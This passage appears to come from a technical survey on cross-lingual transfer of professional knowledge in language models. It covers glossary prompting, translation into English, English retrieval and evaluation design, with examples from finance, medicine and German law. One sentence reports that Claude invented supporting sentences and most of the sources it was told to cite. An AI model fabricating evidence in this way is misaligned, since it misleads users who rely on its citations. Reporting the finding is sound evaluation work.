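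In *Cross-Lingual Reusability of LLM Pipelines*, Choi, George and colleagues (2026) changed the language but kept the American companies and rules. They machine-translated 50 FinanceBench questions about 10-K filings, along with the relevant passages and reference answers, into Hindi, Spanish and German. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered the questions at three reasoning settings. Average accuracy was 78.9% in English, 82.9% in Hindi, about 81% in Spanish and 77.1% in German.

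Hindi leads English by two questions out of 50, so the ranking of languages could easily be due to chance, even with nine sets of answers. The results suggest that these models can use a short translated passage about as well as the original. But they provide little evidence about how well the models handle real Indian reports, which often state amounts in crore (tens of millions) and follow Indian rules.

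### A fair test of operating profit

Operating profit is roughly what a company earns from its business before interest and tax. Canada is a good place to test whether models can find this figure in a company's accounts, because language and accounting rules vary independently there. Most listed Canadian companies use IFRS, but some that are also listed in the United States use US GAAP. Companies of both kinds publish accounts in English and French, including Canadian National Railway, which uses US GAAP.

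| | English version | French version |
|---|---|---|
| IFRS | IFRS companies | The same IFRS companies |
| US GAAP | US GAAP companies | The same US GAAP companies |

Within each row, the company, the figures and the rules stay the same, so a lower score in French probably comes from the language or the translation. Comparing these drops between rows shows whether French lowers scores more under one set of rules. Comparing the scores themselves between rows requires companies of similar size and industry.

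The evaluator will have to search for suitable companies. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) describes a collection of 329 annual accounts, mostly from Canada's public filing portal, that includes only 12 American 10-Ks and 3 filings in French.

All the income statements should be in the same text format, without XBRL labels, and show the same number of years. American reports often show three years, while IFRS requires only two. For example, a 3M income statement reproduced in *FinRule-Bench* (2026) lists operating income for three years as (9,128), 6,539 and 7,369 million dollars, where brackets mark a loss. A statement with more figures gives a model more chances to miss one. In MultiFinGround, Gemini 3.8 Flash missed at least one figure in 27.7% of recognised groups with three to six correct figures, and in 46.3% of those with seven or more.

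The model would first choose the label for a marked figure, then find operating profit for every year shown. The scoring program should accept both "6,539" and the French "6 539". The answer key should use the line each company reports as operating profit and note what it includes, because IFRS won't define the term until a new standard, IFRS 18, takes effect in 2027.

A final question should test whether the model accounts for the difference in rules. Suppose two companies each have revenue of 1,000, other operating costs of 700 and a warehouse lease costing 100 a year. The first uses US GAAP, which deducts the full cost of an ordinary operating lease from operating profit, leaving 200. The second uses IFRS, which splits the cost into depreciation, say 90, and interest of 10. The interest is normally deducted after operating profit, so the company reports 210. A model that finds both figures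 but concludes that the second company's business is more profitable has not accounted for the different treatment of leases.

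## Giving the model a dictionary or glossary

Caillaut and colleagues found that models expanded French financial acronyms much less reliably than English ones. The easiest way to fill such a gap is to put the missing vocabulary in the prompt, which requires no training and works with both commercial and open models. A hospital or law firm may already have a suitable glossary, a list that pairs a field's specialised terms in two languages.

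Suppose a Swedish doctor asks in Swedish which drug to give a patient with *förmaksflimmer*. The procedure has four steps:

1. Find the specialised terms in the question, by matching its words against the glossary or asking a model to pick them out.
2. Look up their equivalents. Here the glossary gives "atrial fibrillation".
3. Insert the pair in the prompt, either in a separate list or directly after the Swedish word.
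4. Have the model answer the question, or translate it if that is the task.

The glossary doesn't name the drug, so it can't help if the model never learned the treatment. It helps if the model has stored the treatment under the English term but fails to connect it with the Swedish one. A similar hint, adding the original form of a name to a model's reasoning, raised accuracy on ECLeKTic by only 2.1 points across scripts.

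### The early gains, and what the dictionaries gave away

Most research on this method concerns translation. Ghazvininejad, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Dictionary-based Phrase-level Prompting of Large Language Models for Machine Translation*, listed up to three possible meanings for each less common word and let the model choose. They used Bloom, a 2022 model with 176 billion parameters, to translate German medical, legal and computing texts and the Koran into English. The average BLEU score, a 0-to-100 measure of how many short word sequences match a reference translation, rose from 28.2 to 37.6. On Wikipedia sentences in ten other languages, the gain was about one point.

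The specialised dictionaries came from existing translations in the same collection as the test texts, so their entries tended to match the wording of the reference translations. When the team deleted entries at random in tests with Indonesian and Malay, a dictionary had to cover between 5% and 20% of the distinct words to do better than no dictionary.

A chained dictionary gives each word in several languages. In *Chain-of-Dictionary Prompting Elicits Translation in Large Language Models*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2023) added five-word chains to the prompt, each giving the source word, its translation in the target language, and its French, German and Portuguese equivalents. They tested GPT-3.5 on translation from English into about 200 languages and scored the results with chrF++, which counts the character and word sequences that match a reference translation.

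| Help given to GPT-3.5 | Average chrF++ |
|---|---|
| None | 35.3 |
| Two-language dictionary | 36.4 |
| Three worked examples | 36.9 |
| Five-language chain | 38.3 |
| The same five languages as separate pairs | 31.2 |

The last two rows contain the same information, but one format helped and the other did harm. The average also hides that 135 languages improved and 65 got worse. The largest gain, from 3.1 to 42.6, was in Serbian in Cyrillic script. Serbian is also written in Latin script, so the dictionary may mainly have shown the model which alphabet to use.

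Translations into English improved in every language, and by more than 20 points in 197 of the 200. Those results are much less convincing, because the team built the dictionary from the English sentences the model was supposed to produce. They removed the English words from the chains but apparently left the French, German and Portuguese ones, which a model can easily translate back into English.

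In *Dictionary Insertion Prompting for Multilingual Reasoning on Multilingual Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and Lam (2024) applied the idea to answering questions. They placed an English equivalent after each word of a question, then asked the model to translate the question, reason in English and answer. They tested a GPT-4o model on school mathematics in ten lower-resource languages, including Kazakh, Xhosa and Buginese.

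| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 11.0% |
| Dictionary before or after the question | 10.0% |
| English inserted after each word | 16.4% |
| Translate, then reason (no dictionary) | 44.9% |
| English inserted, then translate and reason | 61.9% |

Most of the 51-point improvement came from translating and reasoning. The dictionary added 17 points to that, and in Buginese it added 40.

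Even the 17 points probably overstate what an ordinary dictionary would do. The questions were machine translations from English, and the team made the dictionary by showing ChatGPT each English original beside its translation, so the inserted words were close to the original question in a different order. If the translator had garbled a Buginese sentence, the dictionary could restore its meaning, which a dictionary made without the English original could not do. The lower-resource languages that need the most help also often lack a specialised dictionary for professional questions, as the African languages in GlobMed-Bench did.

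### Stronger models gain less

*Leveraging Domain Knowledge at Inference Time for LLM Translation* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) compared term lists with worked examples on German legal, medical and Koran texts. For each passage, the examples were the three most similar sentences in a large collection, with their English translations. A language model had extracted the term list from the same collection. The scores below are from COMET, a model trained to rate translations, here on a scale up to 100.

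| COMET score | Law | Medicine | Koran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B, no help | 84.8 | 85.2 | 75.1 |
| With term list | 85.9 | 87.8 | 74.6 |
| With worked examples | 88.6 | 89.9 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no help | 86.6 | 88.2 | 76.3 |
| With term list | 86.9 | 88.5 | 74.9 |
| With worked examples | 89.3 | 89.9 | 76.4 |

The term list raised the medical score by 2.6 points for Gemma and by 0.3 for Gemini, the stronger model. Gemma also gained 1.9 points when it wrote its own list of medical terms before translating, so it evidently knew many of them already. Some of the gain may have come from solved examples rather than the terms, because the prompts with term lists included three from the same field and the prompts without help had none.

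The worked examples did better in every column, but Li and colleagues found that they mainly showed the model what style to write in, so the improvement may not have come from learning terminology. Legal and medical documents repeat standard phrases, and a translation that reproduces them will score well. Those phrases do little to help a doctor who wants the right drug, so the result doesn't show that worked examples would beat a glossary for answering questions.

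Both of those models date from 2024, but a test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, also found a small effect. In *Translation Asymmetry in LLMs as a Data Augmentation Factor*, Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues (2026) had it translate six varieties of Romansh, a minority language in Switzerland, into German. For each Romansh word, the prompt gave the dictionary form, possible German meanings and, where available, the grammar. The COMET score rose from 91.0 to 91.4. The team kept the dictionary in later experiments because an average score can miss improvements in rare words.

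Gemini was already good at translating out of Romansh, but it was much worse at translating into it and often wrote the wrong variety. A dictionary might have helped more there, but the team didn't test this because prompts with so many entries are expensive. None of these newer experiments tested models on professional questions, so their small gains are only indirect evidence about medicine or law.

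### When the model should ignore the glossary

Models can now follow a glossary closely. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters used the required translation for 94.2% of terms in the 2026 terminology competition at WMT, the main machine translation conference, 2.2 percentage points below the human reference translation. Four other systems used more of the required terms but had lower chrF++ scores.

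A high rate of glossary term use doesn't always mean that the glossary changed the translation. *Lingua Custodi's participation at the WMT 2025 Terminology shared task* (2025) reports that small 2025 models used 40% to 55% of proper glossary terms but 77% to 96% of entries drawn at random from the text. The random entries were mostly ordinary words, which a model would probably have translated the same way without a glossary. The rate means little unless the evaluator also measures it without a glossary.

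Following every glossary entry is also wrong when a word has several senses. "Discharge" can mean fluid from a wound (*Ausfluss* in German) or a patient's release from hospital (*Entlassung*). If the glossary lists only *Entlassung*, a model that always follows it will use that word even when the text is about a wound. The language model developer Cohere trained its translation model on examples that reward following a supplied glossary. *North Small Translate* (2026) acknowledges that a model which copied every entry regardless of context would do well on that data.

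To remedy this, Ghazvininejad and colleagues listed alternative translations and let the model choose. Lu, Yang and colleagues translated each word back into English and dropped it if the meaning still didn't match after three attempts, which removed 29% of the words. But a longer list of alternatives can also do harm. Li and colleagues traced the lower Koran scores to common terms with several equally valid translations.

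Errors in the supplied material affect strong models too. In *Exposing the Cracks* (2025), noisy material in the prompt significantly affected how Claude Sonnet 4 translated idioms, and a smaller set of terminology tests showed a similar trend in other models.

### Asking a model to write the glossary

If no glossary exists, a model can draft one. In *On the Use of LLMs for Specialised Terminology* (July 2026), Minder, Wisniewski and Kübler asked GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek for the French equivalents of 80 English terms from earth and environmental science and 80 from language technology. They used two prompts, one requesting only the equivalents and the other also requesting a translation of a sentence containing the term. One professional translator checked the resulting 1,280 sets of suggestions against specialised texts and term databases. A model got full credit if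 it ranked the correct main term first, and partial credit if it ranked that term lower.

Claude had the highest average score and GPT-4o the lowest, with GPT-5.2 in between. DeepSeek was the most consistent across fields and prompts. Claude did better when it gave only the terms, while the GPT models did better when they also translated the sentence.

Some of the mistakes would be dangerous in a glossary because they look plausible. One model translated "volatile cycling", the movement of substances such as water and carbon dioxide through the Earth, as *recyclage*, French for "recycling". Another suggestion, for "aligner", a program that matches sentences in two texts, was the French verb *aligner*, although the sample sentence clearly used the word as a noun.

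The models' confidence was a poor guide to such errors. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 in particular tended to stay confident when they were wrong. When Minder and colleagues told Claude to support each term with a real source and a sentence from it, it invented every sentence and most of the sources. Claude's score also fell, although a single run can't show that the extra instruction caused this. A bilingual specialist should therefore check a drafted glossary before anyone uses it.

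### A word list from the wrong field

Even a carefully checked list can fail outside the field it was made for. Financial researchers had this problem when they measured the tone of company reports by counting negative words. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, examined American annual reports filed from 1994 to 2008 and found that almost three quarters of the words that the general-purpose Harvard dictionary identified as negative were not typically negative in finance. For example, a company that reports its liabilities is describing its balance sheet, as every company has to.

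The new word list for finance didn't suit every financial document. *Modeling financial analysts' decision making* (2019) applied it to earnings calls, in which analysts question a company's managers. The list marked "question" as negative, so an analyst who said "I have a question" would have made the call seem more negative, and the researchers had to remove the word. They also found 14 words, including "exonerate", that a general list marked as positive and the financial list marked as negative. In a company report, "exonerate" presumably implies an earlier accusation.

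A German translation of the financial list also has to handle compound words. A program that looks for *Verlust* (loss) as a whole word will miss *Konzernverlust* (group loss), while one that searches for the string anywhere will also count *Verlustvortrag*, a loss carried forward, which can reduce a later tax bill. In *Content analysis of business communication*, Bannier, Pauls and Walter (2019) based a German business dictionary on the American list and tested it against general German dictionaries and a machine-learning method. They report that it captured the tone that matters to markets.

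A language model can judge tone without counting words, but a word list in its prompt could lead it to make the same mistake as word counting. If the list labels "liability" as negative, the model could misread the tone of an ordinary balance sheet in any language.

### "Consideration" and the missing rule

Some terms have no equivalent because the other country's law has no such concept. In English law, a promise is generally binding only if the other side gives or promises something in return, which lawyers call consideration. A dictionary may translate "consideration" as *Gegenleistung*, which means what one party provides in exchange for what the other provides, such as the price paid for goods. But German law doesn't require a *Gegenleistung* for a contract to be binding.

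Suppose a supplier offers to sell a customer a machine and promises to keep the offer open for 14 days, without charging for that promise. The supplier withdraws the offer on the fifth day, and the customer tries to accept it on the tenth.

Under English law, the customer is too late. They gave nothing in return for the promise to keep the offer open, so the supplier was free to withdraw it. Under German law, an offer normally binds the person who makes it unless they have ruled that out (section 145 of the Civil Code). The customer can therefore still accept on the tenth day, and the supplier then has to sell the machine.

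A German user might ask whether a supplier is bound even though the customer provided no *Gegenleistung*. Without a glossary, a model might correctly say yes. If a glossary entry in the prompt translates *Gegenleistung* as "consideration", which would be acceptable in many sales contracts, the model might apply English law instead of German law and answer no.

A better entry would explain that English law normally requires consideration for a binding promise and German law does not. A model given only this could still wrongly conclude that all promises made without consideration are binding in Germany, where a promise to make a gift generally has to be notarised. An entry for a term without an equivalent has to name the country, state the rule and include the exceptions that matter for the task.

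### A fair test of a glossary

Scores with and without a glossary could differ because the glossary lengthens the prompt or adds English words, regardless of what its entries contain. A fairer test asks the model every question under four conditions. The scores below are invented and assume 100 medical questions whose terms have good equivalents and 100 questions on German law whose terms don't.

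| Condition | Example of what the prompt adds | Medicine | German law |
|---|---|---|---|
| No glossary | Nothing | 70% | 60% |
| Irrelevant glossary | *Verjährung* = limitation of actions | 69% | 60% |
| Right glossary | *Gegenleistung* = consideration | 78% | 54% |
| Right glossary plus the rule | The same pair, with the German rule on offers | 79% | 85% |

The irrelevant glossary should have as many entries as the right one, and they should be correct entries for other questions in the same field. Random words from the question itself are a poor choice because they could help the model read it. In this example, the irrelevant entries make almost no difference, so the 9-point gain in medicine comes from the right terms. In law, the right terms lower the score by 6 points and the rule raises it by 31.

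Because the prompt now contains the law the model needs, the 31 points show only that it can read a rule and apply it, not that it has regained access to stored knowledge. An evaluator can add a run with the rule alone to test whether the glossary pair contributes anything at that stage.

If the right medical glossary corrected 15 of 100 answers and made 6 correct ones wrong, McNemar's test would give a statistic of 3.86, barely above the significance threshold of 3.84. With 21 changed answers, a hundred questions are therefore just enough to detect a gain of 9 points and too few to detect a gain of 3.

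Whoever compiles the glossary should work from the questions in the target language, without seeing the English originals or the answers. Otherwise the glossary may reveal the wording, as the dictionary for the mathematics questions did. The test should also include words whose listed translation is wrong in context, so that a model can't do well by copying every entry.

The evaluator should then ask the model the same questions in English, adding the same rules in the last condition. If the rules raise the English and German scores equally, they make the model more useful but don't narrow the transfer gap.

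## Translating into English before answering

A glossary supplies English equivalents for a few terms. Translating the whole question lets the model work in English from the start, but it can also change the question's meaning or remove clues about which country it concerns.

There are four main ways to bring English in:

- Full translation puts the whole question into English. The model answers in English, and a translation system or the model itself turns the answer back into the user's language.
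- Partial translation changes only some parts of the prompt, such as the instructions or a supplied document.
- English reasoning leaves the question as it is but tells the model to think in English before answering in the user's language.
- English evidence also leaves the question alone, but adds documents from a search in English.

English evidence can give the model facts it never learned. The other methods only help it use what it has stored or what the user has supplied.

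### How good the translation has to be

Suppose a translator preserves the meaning of a question with probability *q*. Let *E* be the model's score on correctly translated questions and *D* its score on damaged ones. Its accuracy after translation is then

accuracy = *qE* + (1 − *q*)*D*.

Translation pays if this is higher than *U*, the score on the untranslated questions, which requires

*q* > (*U* − *D*) / (*E* − *D*).

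If a model scores 80% in English, 30% on questions damaged in translation and 70% on untranslated ones, translating raises its score only if the translator preserves more than (70 − 30)/(80 − 30) = 80% of the questions. A translator that preserves 90% raises the score to 75%, while one that preserves 70% lowers it to 65%.

The threshold depends heavily on how well the model does without translation:

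| Untranslated score | Share of questions the translator must preserve |
|---|---|
| 40% | more than 20% |
| 60% | more than 60% |
| 70% | more than 80% |
| 78% | more than 96% |

Translating into English can therefore help a model that is weak in a language even if the translator is poor, but a model that is nearly as good in that language as in English needs an almost flawless translator. Reasoning moves a model down this table by shrinking its loss. The largest Swedish loss that Molavi and colleagues measured was 12.4 points without reasoning and 2.7 with it. With the same scores of 80% and 30%, those losses correspond to thresholds of 75% and 95%. *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, showed no overall language gap in diagnosing patients, so translation had no overall gap to close. Every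 other model in the study did show one.

Written answers also have to be translated back into the language of the question. If this makes one correct answer in 15 wrong, the 75% in the example falls to 70% and the gain disappears.

Fluency is a poor guide to *q*, because a fluent translation can still change the answer. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a school mathematics problem in which a glass costs $5 and every second glass costs 60% of that. A human translator's German version applied the discount to every glass after the first. Sixteen glasses cost $64 in the original and $50 in the German version, so a model that solves the German version correctly gets the wrong answer to the original problem.

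Machine translation sometimes does little harm on general material. *mmPISA-bench* (2026) tested two models in 43 languages on reading and mathematics questions from PISA, an international school test. The models did no worse on machine translations than on human ones. Machine translation probably does more harm on specialised text, since expert revision of the machine translations in *HealMed* changed some medical scores by several points.

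### Who gains from full translation

In *Is Translation All You Need?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) expected translation to help mainly English-centred models rather than multilingual ones. They tested two models that rely heavily on English, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and two that are strong in both Chinese and English, Qwen1.5 and Yi. All four models predate 2025, so the results are useful mainly for comparing the two types of model.

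Translating into English with Google Translate raised Llama 2 70B's average score across six general tests from 42.5 to 56.4 in higher-resource languages and from 29.5 to 54.4 in lower-resource ones. On Chinese mathematics problems, translation added 37.2 points for GPT-3.5 and 16 for Llama 2, but only 8 for Yi and 2.8 for Qwen1.5.

However, the models were instructed to work step by step on the translated problems but not in the baseline. When Qwen1.5 also worked step by step in Chinese, it scored 83.2%, compared with 81.6% on the translated problems, so translation slightly lowered its score instead of raising it. Yi still gained 6 points from translation in the same comparison.

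The team also collected requests in ten languages from a website where people share their ChatGPT conversations, and had GPT-4o judge the models' answers. Llama 2 did better with translated requests in every language, but GPT-3.5 did better with the originals in Japanese, Chinese and Spanish. On Chinese exam questions about language and social science, translation lowered the scores of both Qwen1.5 and Yi.

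*No One Fits All* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows the differences between languages more clearly. It tested DeepSeek-V3.1, a 2025 model, on a general-knowledge exam in ten languages. The last two columns of the table below apply the formula above, assuming the model would score 87% in English and 30% on damaged questions. The 87% is about what it scored on questions translated from Spanish.

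| | Original language | Translated into English | Share that must survive | Share that apparently survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.4% | 86.0% | 99% | 98% |
| German | 84.6% | 85.5% | 96% | 97% |
| Bengali | 79.9% | 83.0% | 88% | 93% |
| Swahili | 71.7% | 79.2% | 73% | 86% |
| Yoruba | 39.0% | 61.6% | 16% | 55% |

On these assumptions, translation damaged nearly half of the Yoruba questions but still raised the score by 22.6 points, because the model did so badly in Yoruba. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern when they ranked translations by similarity to the English originals. Translation raised scores by 14.2 points on the least similar tenth and by 9.3 points overall. They conclude that a language's resources matter more than translation quality, which follows from the formula when *U* varies more than *q*.

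The average gain of 9.2 points from translation is misleading, because it falls to 4.9 points without Korean. The model scored 36.1% on the Korean questions and 84.8% on their translations. The original prompt probably caused the low Korean score, since a different Korean prompt raised the score from 36.7% to 77.6% in another of Wu and colleagues' comparisons. They suggest that the model's training included very little Korean, but that is hard to believe of a model that scored 79.9% in Bengali.

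The exam questions were also originally written in English, so translating a Yoruba version back partly restores wording the model may have seen in training. Translation may help less with a question from a Yoruba patient, which has no English original.

### Letting a program choose

Neither the original nor the translated version of a question is always better, so Wu and colleagues trained a small program, called a router, to choose between them. The model answers both versions. The router then compares the two, relying most on how much their wording overlaps, and picks one answer. They trained it on a tenth of the exam questions, using only those for which exactly one version led to a correct answer.

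On the remaining questions, the router scored 82.3%, compared with 81.7% for always translating. A perfect router would have scored 88.3%, though partly by luck, because it gets credit if either of two attempts happens to be right. A much simpler rule, translating everything except Chinese, would have scored about 81.8%. The router therefore gains about half a point over a rule that an evaluator could choose from a table of scores by language, and it requires two answers to every question.

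Asking the model to decide whether to translate worked less well. In a separate comparison, this averaged 82.8%, compared with 84.0% for always translating.

### Questions that belong to a place

Translation does worst on questions about local life. *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,610 questions in 14 languages about everyday situations in 51 countries and regions, including visas and work permits. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, answered 44.48% correctly in the original languages and 36.40% when they were translated into English. This loss of 8.08 points is far too large to be chance with so many questions.

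GPT-4o produced the English versions and human annotators checked them, so translation errors probably explain only part of the loss. Lin and colleagues think that translation dilutes the cultural context. One reason to expect this is that they avoided stating where a scenario takes place, so that models would have to infer it from vocabulary and institutions. Translating a Vietnamese question into English removes a clue that it is probably about Vietnam. The model may also have searched the web in English and found less relevant pages.

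The team's choice of questions can't explain the loss. They removed every question that all 15 of their test set-ups answered correctly in the original language, which should have lowered the original-language score. A similar filter favoured English in MultiNRC, where scores on Spanish and Chinese mathematics questions rose after translation into English.

*The Masked Advantage*, from June 2026, separates a model's skill in a language from its access to local knowledge. It covers 13 languages and about 80 models. Each model has an ability in each language and each question has a difficulty, and

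chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

This puts easy and hard questions on the same scale. The study then calculates three differences:

- GlobalGap is the model's ability in the local language minus its ability in English, on questions that don't depend on any culture.
- LocalGap is the same difference on questions about the local culture.
- KnowledgeGap is LocalGap minus GlobalGap.

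The average GlobalGap was −0.79. With this gap, a model that had a 70% chance of answering a question correctly in English would have a 51% chance in the local language.

| Languages, from lower to higher resources | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
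| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of model-language pairs. *The Masked Advantage* concludes that models nearly always access local knowledge better in the local language, but that weaker language skills often hide this advantage.

However, the design exaggerates that advantage. The general questions were written in English and the local ones in the local language, so each set favours its original language. If *L* is the language loss and *O* the original-wording advantage from the two-way translation test, and *K* is any real advantage in reaching local knowledge, then GlobalGap is −*L* − *O*, LocalGap is *K* − *L* + *O*, and KnowledgeGap is *K* + 2*O*. KnowledgeGap would therefore be positive even if *K* were zero. Native speakers kept only good translations of the local questions, which should reduce *O* but not remove it.

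An evaluator needs LocalGap to decide whether to translate, because a user can't avoid the effects of a model's weak Telugu when asking questions in that language. On average, translating local questions into English worked better in most of the languages, but not in Chinese or French. The better choice also depends on the model. Chinese models had a LocalGap of +1.07 in Chinese, compared with +0.28 for the others. The four proprietary models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, mostly answered local questions better in the local language.

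These prompts named the country, unlike the ones in *CulturALL*, so translation didn't hide which country was meant. The models also answered without reasoning, which may have made their language skills look weaker than they are in normal use.

### Keeping the documents in the original language

A translator has many more chances to make a mistake in a contract or court file than in a short question. Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025), in *Beyond English*, therefore tried translating only parts of the prompt. They varied the language of the instructions, main text, worked examples and answer, and tested up to 24 combinations in 35 languages on models from 2024 or earlier.

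The best of the 24 combinations beat full translation in 92% of the languages and no translation in 90%. But the 24 include full translation and no translation, so the best combination could never score lower than either. With at most 250 examples per language, some combination would also score higher by chance. For a fair test, researchers would choose the combination on one set of questions and score it on another.

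Their more useful finding is that models scored higher at extracting answers from a text when the text stayed in its original language, especially in lower-resource languages. An answer copied from an English translation has to be translated back, and it may then no longer match the source. This suggests leaving a Greek contract in Greek when a lawyer wants the model to find its notice clause.

The best language for the instructions varies between models. In *How and Where to Translate?*, Gupta, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) had five small models sort French and Hindi customer requests into categories. Translating the English instructions and categories into Hindi cut Mistral Nemo's accuracy from 45.4% to about 30%. Translating them into French raised the accuracy of BLOOMZ, a model trained for many languages, from 18.6% to about 21%.

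Abu Shairah, AlHarbi and colleagues (2025) tested English reasoning directly on Arabic legal cases. In *ALARB*, they collected more than 13,000 cases from Saudi commercial courts and asked models to predict the verdict from the facts and the relevant legal articles. They did not translate whole cases because translation lowered the quality of the legal text. Instead, for 100 cases, they translated only the verdicts, left the facts and articles in Arabic, and told the models to reason and answer in English.

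| Predicted verdicts | Fully correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, reasoning in Arabic | 29.6% | 40.8% | 29.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B, reasoning in English | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning in Arabic | 46% | 28.8% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning in English | 45% | 27% | 28% |

Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that Gemma benefits greatly from reasoning in English, while GPT-4o hardly changes. The evidence that Gemma benefits is weak because its English score of 39% comes from a sample of 100 cases, whereas the Arabic score comes from 1,329. The 95% interval around the English score runs from about 29% to 49%, which just includes the Arabic score.

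Gemma's share of incorrect verdicts also stayed almost the same. The improvement came from partly correct verdicts becoming fully correct, and graders were told to use "partly correct" mostly for small differences in style and expression. Using English may have brought Gemma's wording closer to the reference verdict without improving its legal reasoning.

A model that reasons in English can still make translation errors, because it has to interpret the question in English. In an example from *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025), a man sends two letters to each of several people. A model reasoning in English took this to mean two letters in total and got the answer wrong, while reasoning in the question's own language gave the right answer.

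### Adding English medical evidence

Yeginbergen and colleagues gave models web pages to read alongside the question instead of translating it. They tested nine open models from 2024 and 2025, with 8 to 72 billion parameters, on 125 clinical cases from Spanish medical exams in six languages. Each model answered without any pages, then with ten pages in English, ten in the language of the question, or five of each.

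| Average of nine models | No documents | English web pages | Pages in the question's language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 69.4% | 77.2% | 75.6% |
| French | 69.9% | 78.0% | 74.1% |
| Italian | 69.2% | 77.7% | 75.4% |
| Basque | 55.6% | 68.2% | 60.0% |
| Kazakh | 54.4% | 66.9% | 48.2% |

The Kazakh figure in the last column is recalculated from the nine models' scores, because the published average doesn't match them.

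English pages worked better than local-language pages in all five languages. They also narrowed the gap with English, where the same kind of search raised the score only from 72.7% to 76.0%. The Basque gap shrank from about 17 points to 8, and the Spanish gap disappeared.

Yeginbergen and colleagues recommend English pages alone for Spanish, French and Italian. For Basque and Kazakh, a mixture of English and local pages did best and brought accuracy close to that of the other languages. A mixture also did best when language models wrote the background material themselves. Basque accuracy was 66.2% with English explanations, 64.5% with Basque ones and 70.4% with both.

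Using only pages in Basque or Kazakh gave poor results, probably because there were so few of them. The search tool found nothing for 17.7% of the Basque queries and 22.1% of the Kazakh ones, compared with 1.4% of the English ones.

The benefit of documents depends on what the model already knows. Yeginbergen and colleagues report that documents lowered the scores of models with 70 billion or more parameters by 2.4% on average. But in their results for English web pages, both of the largest models improved on average across the six languages. Qwen2.5-72B gained 12 points each in Basque and Kazakh and changed little in the other languages, so documents seem to help a large model mainly in the languages it handles poorly.

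The small advantage of English pages over Spanish ones could be due to chance, since the comparison used 125 cases. Spanish medical exams are public, so some of the pages may have contained the answers. English evidence suits these questions because most of the medicine is the same everywhere, but for a question about a Kazakh prescribing rule, English pages could supply another country's rule.

### What English cannot repair

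Translation can't supply a rule the model never learned, such as the German dismissal deadline. In the formula, *E* is then no higher than *U*, so even a perfect translation wouldn't help. An English summary of the statute would help only if it were accurate and up to date.

Translation also does not correct a wrong assumption about the user's country, and it can introduce one. A worker in Vienna who asks in German about the deadline for challenging a dismissal might get Germany's deadline, but if the question is translated into English, the worker might get an American one. Adding "in Austria" before translating fixes this, but requires knowing where the user lives.

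Translation can also erase distinctions between terms. German law has two kinds of appeal that English translators often call simply an "appeal". A *Berufung* can re-examine the facts, while a *Revision* generally reviews only errors of law. If someone asks whether they can present new evidence in the *Revision* and the translation says "on appeal", the model may answer that this is sometimes possible, which is true of a *Berufung* but generally wrong for a *Revision*. Keeping the German term in brackets in the English question would preserve the distinction, if the model knows the term.

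Translation sometimes makes a question unanswerable. Liu and colleagues show a Swahili exam question about a proverb, where translation turned two of the possible answers into "sedation" and "smallpox". Knowledge in English would not help a model choose between them.

### The baseline to report

The score after translation should always appear beside the same model's score on the untranslated questions, with reasoning switched on in both cases. Otherwise, translation gets the credit for gains that reasoning would have brought in the original language, as happened with Qwen1.5 in Chinese. A few further runs help to show where a gain or loss comes from:

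| Version of the question | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Original language, reasoning on | The baseline |
| Original language, with an instruction to reason in English | Whether a separate translator is needed at all |
| Machine translation into English | The result that users would actually get |
| Expert translation into English | The most that a better translator could achieve |

If the expert translation scores only a point or two above the baseline, improving the machine translator isn't worth the effort. If it scores far above both the baseline and the machine translation, the machine translator is limiting the score. A bilingual professional can then read a sample of the machine translations and count how many still have the same correct answer, to estimate *q* directly.

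The evaluator should report universal and country-bound questions separately, because a gain in pharmacology can hide a loss in prescribing law. The evaluator should also run the country-bound questions twice, once with the country named and once without. If translation lowers the score only when the country isn't named, it has removed a clue to the country that the user could easily supply.

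## Training the model further on the language or the profession

Translation can't supply a rule that the model never learned, but further training can. The right text to train on depends on why the model fails:

- General text in the target language should help a model that misreads questions, and may help it reach what it has stored. It contains few professional facts.
- Professional text in English should supply missing facts, but they help in another language only if the model can carry them over.
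- Professional text in the target language should supply the facts and the terms for them. It also supplies local rules if it comes from the right country.

The Turkish-speaking worker in Germany needs a model that has learned German law and can use it in Turkish, and none of these quite fits that need. General Turkish text would help the model read the question but would rarely mention the three-week deadline. English legal collections are often American, and Turkish legal text mostly describes Turkish law, so training on either could make the model more likely to answer from another country's law.

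### More text in the language

Takase and Honda compared open models with versions that other developers had trained further on Japanese text and then tuned to follow instructions. In the table, each indented model is based on the nearest unindented model above it.

| Accuracy (%) | Maths, English | Maths, Japanese | MMLU-ProX, English | MMLU-ProX, Japanese | Quiz on Japan (JAQKET) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
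| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.8 | 53.2 | 43.5 | 28.7 | 27.5 |
| – Swallow | 76.8 | 60.0 | 43.0 | 36.2 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 87.2 | 76.0 | 68.7 | 61.2 | 49.9 |
| – ABEJA | 90.8 | 32.8 | 66.3 | 58.1 | 70.5 |
| – ELYZA | 61.6 | 69.2 | 61.7 | 62.9 | 61.7 |

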